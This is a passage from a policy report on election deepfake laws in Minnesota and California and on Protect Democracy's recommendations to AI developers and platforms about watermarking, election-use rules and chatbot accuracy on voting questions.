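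Another weakness of the as-applied defense is that a speaker can use it only after being sued. Mendez thought that satirists would add the state's label to avoid that risk, and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The parody rulings that Protect Democracy cited from New York and Texas concerned criminal impersonation laws, under which a prosecutor must decide that a case is worth bringing. Under AB 2839, a viewer who disliked a video could sue without a prosecutor's approval, and a parodist with a winning defense would still have to pay a lawyer to present it.

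### The Minnesota cases

Kohls has also challenged Minnesota's ban on deepfakes, with a different result. Prosecutors can enforce the ban against fakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to periods before party nominating conventions and during absentee voting, and candidates who break the law now forfeit their nomination or office. The law has no exception for parody. Kohls's co-plaintiff in *Kohls v. Ellison* is Mary Franson, a state legislator who voted for the law in 2023 and later shared Musk's post of the Harris video without saying it was a parody.

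The federal trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to block the law in January 2025. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Minnesota, affirmed her decision in February 2026 in *Kohls v. Ellison*, an opinion by Chief Judge Colloton (2026). The panel held that videos labeled as parody are not deepfakes under the statute, because viewers can see from the label that the statements are not meant as fact. This is essentially the first of the two defenses Protect Democracy had proposed for Kohls. The holding defeated his lawsuit, because it meant he faced no credible threat of prosecution and so had no standing to sue.

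Franson did have standing. Without a label, a reasonable person could have believed the video, and there was evidence that a governor and a U.S. senator thought it was realistic. But she had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction, and the panel held that the delay justified refusing one. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI, 2026) asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. They objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that under the statute, only the video's realism matters. Their objection has force, since a title can disappear when someone else reposts the video. On the panel's reading, Kohls's original post was lawful, but Franson's repost of the same video was arguably a crime. The Liberty Justice Center's *Kohls v. Ellison* describes another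 request for rehearing, in which the group warned that parodists would risk government investigation or prosecution.

Kohls said the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he offered little evidence. The panel noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that he had not shown that anyone held back or that he lost income. The number of reposts doesn't rule out deterrence, though. Most people sharing a video about a national election probably never thought about a Minnesota statute, and people who decide not to post leave little evidence.

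X Corp. ran into the same obstacle as Kohls. It sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in 2025. Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). She let X proceed with a claim under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but dismissed that claim for lack of standing on December 2, 2025. The order, as quoted in Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), found that X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes knowingly or recklessly. X also had not shown any intent to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted this last point at oral argument.

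In both cases, a narrow reading of the law protected the speaker but also kept the speaker from getting a ruling on whether the law is valid. The Eighth Circuit has since denied rehearing, and the trial court is holding the Kohls case for possible coordination with X's case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). X has amended its complaint, and Ellison has asked Provinzino to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Neither case has a known ruling on the First Amendment question.

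If Provinzino reaches that question, Minnesota may need evidence that counterspeech is not enough, which California failed to provide. Jeff Hancock, one of Ellison's experts, submitted a declaration on that point, but it cited a fake journal article generated by ChatGPT, and Provinzino excluded it. The democracy group States United represented Ellison free of charge in the appeal, according to its *Kohls v. Ellison* page.

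### Who may sue

Minnesota relies partly on prosecutors, while AB 2839 let anyone who received a prohibited deepfake sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees. Recipients could also sue people who had only republished it, although broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. Defamation law lets only the person harmed sue. Mendez wrote that AB 2839 let "almost anyone" act "as a censorship czar", and he called this the most significant way in which it went beyond the traditional exceptions to the First Amendment.

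The fake confession shows how much the rules differ. Wisconsin is included here because Protect Democracy recommended its law as a model.

| Law | Does it cover the fake confession? | Who could take the publisher to court? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839, as passed in 2024 | Yes, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after | The official, candidates and anyone who received the video |
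| Minnesota's deepfake law | Only before the vote, and only if the publisher meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors; the official and any candidate whom the video is likely to injure could also seek an injunction |
| Wisconsin's label law | Probably not, unless the video also urges people to vote a certain way | The state Ethics Commission enforces the law |
| Ordinary defamation law | Yes, at any time | The official |

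If the video appeared the day after the election, the official would probably have no claim under Minnesota's or Wisconsin's deepfake law. Mendez's suggested fix for AB 2839 would not help either, because it would limit suits to candidates who had actually suffered harm. A law that also let the people depicted sue would cover the official without giving every viewer the same right.

If only candidates and the people depicted could sue, there might be no one to challenge a forged picture of shredded ballots that depicts nobody. Letting recipients sue avoids this problem. The state could let election officials sue instead, but an official who belongs to a party might choose targets for partisan reasons. The brief does not discuss this choice or separately defend AB 2839's rule. It mentions a suit against Kohls only to explain how he would defend himself.

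Protect Democracy's own lawsuits follow the traditional model. The organization told Mendez in its motion that it had brought several defamation cases over knowing falsehoods about election workers and voters. In the best known, it helped represent Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two Georgia election workers whom Rudy Giuliani falsely accused of fraud after the 2020 election. A jury awarded them about $148 million in December 2023, and they settled with him in January 2025. Protect Democracy also represented Mark Andrews, a Georgia voter whom the film *2000 Mules* falsely portrayed as taking part in ballot fraud. The film's distributor, Salem Media, apologized to Andrews in May 2024 and withdrew the film.

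In both cases, the people harmed by the lies brought the suit. This is evidence of how Protect Democracy litigates, but it doesn't show who the group thinks should be able to sue under a deepfake law. The cases support Mendez's point that existing law can provide redress, though Freeman and Moss waited three years for their verdict. A deepfake law probably wouldn't have helped them or Andrews, because the accusations against all three were based on false descriptions of real surveillance footage.

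## What it asks of AI developers and platforms

A lawsuit can begin only after someone has published a fake. Protect Democracy's requests to technology companies were meant to work earlier, while people are making a fake or starting to spread it. Schneidman (2024), in *The Shortlist*, made seven recommendations on the organization's behalf in March 2024, eight months before the presidential election. Four of them applied to each of three kinds of service:

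| Recommendation | Social media | Messaging | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and fund election teams from six months before the election until Inauguration Day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give users accurate, authoritative information about voting and results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cap how often an account can use features such as inviting, sharing and forwarding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit how far posts from new or suspicious accounts spread | Yes | No | No |
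| Ban coordinated fake accounts, and act on weaker evidence of them near the election | No | Yes | No |
| Mark AI-made images, video and audio as synthetic | No | No | Yes |
| Publish rules against using the service to interfere with elections | No | No | Yes |

### The requests to AI developers

Schneidman asked developers to use at least one direct and one indirect disclosure method for images, video and audio that their models generate or modify. Direct disclosure is a label visible to viewers, such as a watermark. Indirect disclosure is a signal for platforms and software. It can be signed metadata (a record of origin attached to the file) or an invisible watermark (a pattern hidden in the picture or sound). Schneidman also asked developers to teach the public what the labels mean. The request does not cover text, although Protect Democracy's 2023 analysis included forged ballot tallies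 among the dangers.

Protect Democracy also asks developers to prohibit users from presenting a model's output as not synthetic. The rule would apply to people who use the developer's own app and to companies that build products on its model. Schneidman cited a 2023 Google policy that prohibits people from claiming that a human made AI content if they intend to deceive. Protect Democracy's version doesn't require intent to deceive, so it would also cover someone who signs a letter to the editor that a chatbot wrote, though the developer would rarely find out.

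In early 2024, few generative AI services had election rules like those of the older social networks. Schneidman wanted developers to prohibit election interference and to name two examples: spreading falsehoods about election laws or procedures, and intimidating voters or election officials. Users can't easily tell whether a general ban on "harmful" content covers voter suppression. The rules mattered most for business customers and people who connect their own software to a model, because these users can produce content in bulk.

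Those rules would cover a cloned voice that announces the wrong polling day. They probably wouldn't cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, which the developer would only have to mark as synthetic. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) went further and asked developers to prohibit realistic images, video and audio of political figures. That would prevent the bribe video, but also any parody as realistic as the Harris one.

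Protect Democracy wanted chatbots to direct people who ask about voting to authoritative sources. Its example was OpenAI's plan to send ChatGPT users with questions about election procedure to CanIVote.org, under a partnership with the National Association of Secretaries of State. At a minimum, it said, developers should train their models to refuse election questions they cannot answer accurately and consistently.

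### One fake image, from generator to feed

If someone asks an image generator for a photograph of an election worker shredding ballots, and the developer has followed the recommendations, the picture comes with a visible label in one corner and an indirect signal. A dishonest user can crop out the label in a few seconds. Schneidman conceded that visible marks were unlikely to withstand people determined to get around them. The indirect signal is a backup that lets a social network's software detect that an AI model made the picture, even after the user crops and uploads it.

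A screenshot of an image doesn't keep its metadata, but it may keep an invisible watermark, which is part of the picture. Protect Democracy asked for only one of these two indirect methods, so a developer could comply with metadata alone.

The four recommendations addressed to social media companies also do not include looking for the signal or telling users about it. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a letter from 24 organizations, asks developers to attach durable provenance data and asks platforms to detect it and add a clear label. Protect Democracy did not sign the letter.

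Even with that step, a skilled forger could get the picture through. OpenAI offers a tool that checks images for its signals, but it acknowledges in its FAQ that a determined person can strip them (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). A forger can also avoid the signals from the start by using an openly released model, a gap that Protect Democracy pointed out in 2023. Someone running such a model on their own computer can leave out the watermark and has no account for the developer to suspend.

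*The Shortlist* doesn't discuss openly released models. This is the most serious weakness in the disclosure request, because the people most determined to deceive have the most reason to use those models. Labeling could even help these people if viewers came to assume that unlabeled pictures were real. Disclosure would work better against careless users and people who unknowingly share fakes.

The New Hampshire robocall is a harder case than the picture. A phone call doesn't transmit a file's metadata, and a person answering the phone can't check for a watermark. A spoken notice would reach the voter, but the caller could cut it out of the recording. The proposed election rules might be more useful here, because they would give the developer clear grounds to close the caller's account.

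Labels on synthetic media also don't help when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake. In 2023 Protect Democracy suggested that campaigns and journalists digitally sign their material to help prove it was theirs. The 2024 recommendations include nothing similar, but the Verified Voting letter asks platforms to read provenance data from cameras and label human-made content too.

Schneidman cited no evidence that people notice labels on synthetic media or judge it differently because of them. The case for direct disclosure, and much of the case for laws like Wisconsin's, depends on people doing both. If viewers overlook the label, or distrust a harmless ad as much as a deceptive one because both carry it, the label doesn't help them decide how much weight to give a message.

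### Limits on conduct instead of bans on content

Protect Democracy wanted measures that would put safeguards "along the path to scaled production or distribution" without censorship. It did not ask companies to ban large categories of content or expect them to catch every harmful post. It also recognized that a House subcommittee and the lawsuit *Murthy v. Missouri* had put pressure on companies' election work and on their contacts with government. Voluntary measures also have a legal advantage, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private companies.

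This approach assumes that a few people do much of the damage by using a service in abnormal ways. Schneidman cited an internal Facebook analysis of the first "Stop the Steal" group, which grew to 360,000 members in 24 hours after the 2020 election. Just 0.3 percent of users sent 30 percent of the invitations. A cap on invitations would have slowed its growth without requiring Facebook to decide whether the group's claims were true.

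That is good evidence for capping invitations, but a deepfake can spread without any abnormal behavior. Elon Musk's account was neither new nor obviously suspicious when he spread the Harris parody with a single repost, so none of the proposed account limits would have stopped it.

Protect Democracy did not apply the principle strictly, either. It suggested that social networks set tighter caps for accounts that relate to voting or elections, which would require them to sort accounts by subject. It also wanted AI developers to prohibit some falsehoods outright. These exceptions are narrow, and a false polling date is much easier to identify than a misleading video of a candidate.

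### AB 2655 and Section 230

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. They had to remove covered deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Platforms would have had to decide quickly whether each reported video met the legal definition of deceptive. Protect Democracy's recommendations mostly don't require such decisions.

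Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on August 5, 2025. He relied on Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, and did not reach the First Amendment arguments, Courthouse News reported. Striking only part of the statute could not save the rest, because federal law preempted all of it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law violates Section 230 and is preempted by it. The judgment was for X Corp. and Rumble, according to MLex's *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025). Other platforms would have to bring their own challenge if California tried to enforce the law against them, though the same reasoning would help them.

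Even if California wins its pending appeal, the win might not revive the law for long, because the First Amendment objections would remain unresolved.

Protect Democracy has no known position on AB 2655. Neither its AI lab's page nor its *Technology, data & democracy*, which describes its current aims, mentions the law. Its other work gives reasons to expect either support or opposition. It was wary of content bans in 2024, but it favors labels, which AB 2655 required for some content.

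The ruling would also matter if a legislature made Protect Democracy's requests mandatory. According to the Washington Examiner, Mendez said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". A company whose model generated a video could not say that so easily, so a law requiring developers to watermark their models' output would probably have a better chance under Section 230 than one requiring platforms to remove users' posts. It could still face the First Amendment objections to compelled labels.

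### What companies were doing in 2026

Protect Democracy does not appear to have updated its recommendations for the 2026 midterms, as its AI lab's page still pointed to the 2024 list in July 2026. Its page on technology policy repeats the requests for accurate election information, well-resourced election teams and caps on posting, and adds that the organization advises state and federal policymakers on AI.

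By June 2026, OpenAI and Google were doing more on indirect disclosure than Protect Democracy had asked. As Bernard described, OpenAI marks the media its models generate with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed, and with metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Google uses SynthID in all its generative products, apparently including those that write text, and its Gemini chatbot can detect the watermark in files that users upload. Viewers cannot see either signal, so they have to check the file themselves or rely on a platform to display a label. Meta reads C2PA data to identify AI-made posts on its social networks. Anthropic has no models that generate images, video or audio.

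Companies' election rules vary more. OpenAI's election statement prohibits deceptive uses and "scaled campaign messaging" for or against candidates, and suggests that campaigns may use its products in other ways, but its formal policy bans any use for political campaigning. Anthropic has similar prohibitions, and tests how its models respond to legitimate and illegitimate election requests. Google's election statement covers deceptive ads and YouTube videos but doesn't describe safeguards against making deceptive media with its own image and video generators. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI, and no sign that Microsoft had updated the commitments it made before the 2024 election.

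Companies can also withdraw voluntary measures. Verified Voting and the other signers complained that several platforms had cut back their election programs over the previous year and a half, and that some now relied only on tools such as user-written notes. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner argued that voluntary promises were no longer enough, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. But his letter can't compel companies to act, and Warner (2026) ended it by inviting them to commit publicly to his own list of measures.

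### Chatbots and voting questions

OpenAI uses the nonprofit Democracy Works as a source for answers about voting and registration, and Anthropic displays banners that send users to the group's TurboVote site. Tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots have become more accurate but still don't reliably refer people to official sources.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with official information. In fall 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a verifiable error. In early 2026, the researchers found none in 402 responses, most of them about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. But ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers. Google did so in 55.6 percent of its written summaries, until it began replacing many of them with lists of links.

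Other researchers found more problems when they asked harder questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. Of the English answers, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or wrong. More than half of these had the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. But 12 percent of all English answers were outdated or wrong and could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late.

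OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the English questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 84 percent. The other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent. Protect Democracy had asked companies to make election information accessible to people who don't speak English.

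Voters may have seen fewer errors than these figures suggest. The researchers reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in consumer apps. They also chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. The models did much better when a question contained a false claim about elections, and none endorsed such claims in more than 4 percent of its English answers.

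Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a third test, by Forum AI, in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That looks worse than the first two results, but the researchers asked about the news in general, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives someone the wrong registration deadline.

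Protect Democracy's minimum standard would have required the four weaker models in the June test to refuse many of the questions they answered. But companies seem to be moving away from refusals. Gemini and Google's AI Mode now respond to election questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure bias. The Verified Voting letter, by contrast, says chatbots should not answer questions about registration, eligibility or how, when and where to vote, and should send users to election offices or trusted nonpartisan groups.

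Protect Democracy's position lies between these two, but it requires developers to know in advance which questions their models will get wrong. That is difficult when rules differ by county and change between elections. Linking to the relevant election office in every answer would be a simpler safeguard. ChatGPT already comes close to this for one question. When States United asked it for the nearest polling place, it mentioned a state election site 88.2 percent of the time.
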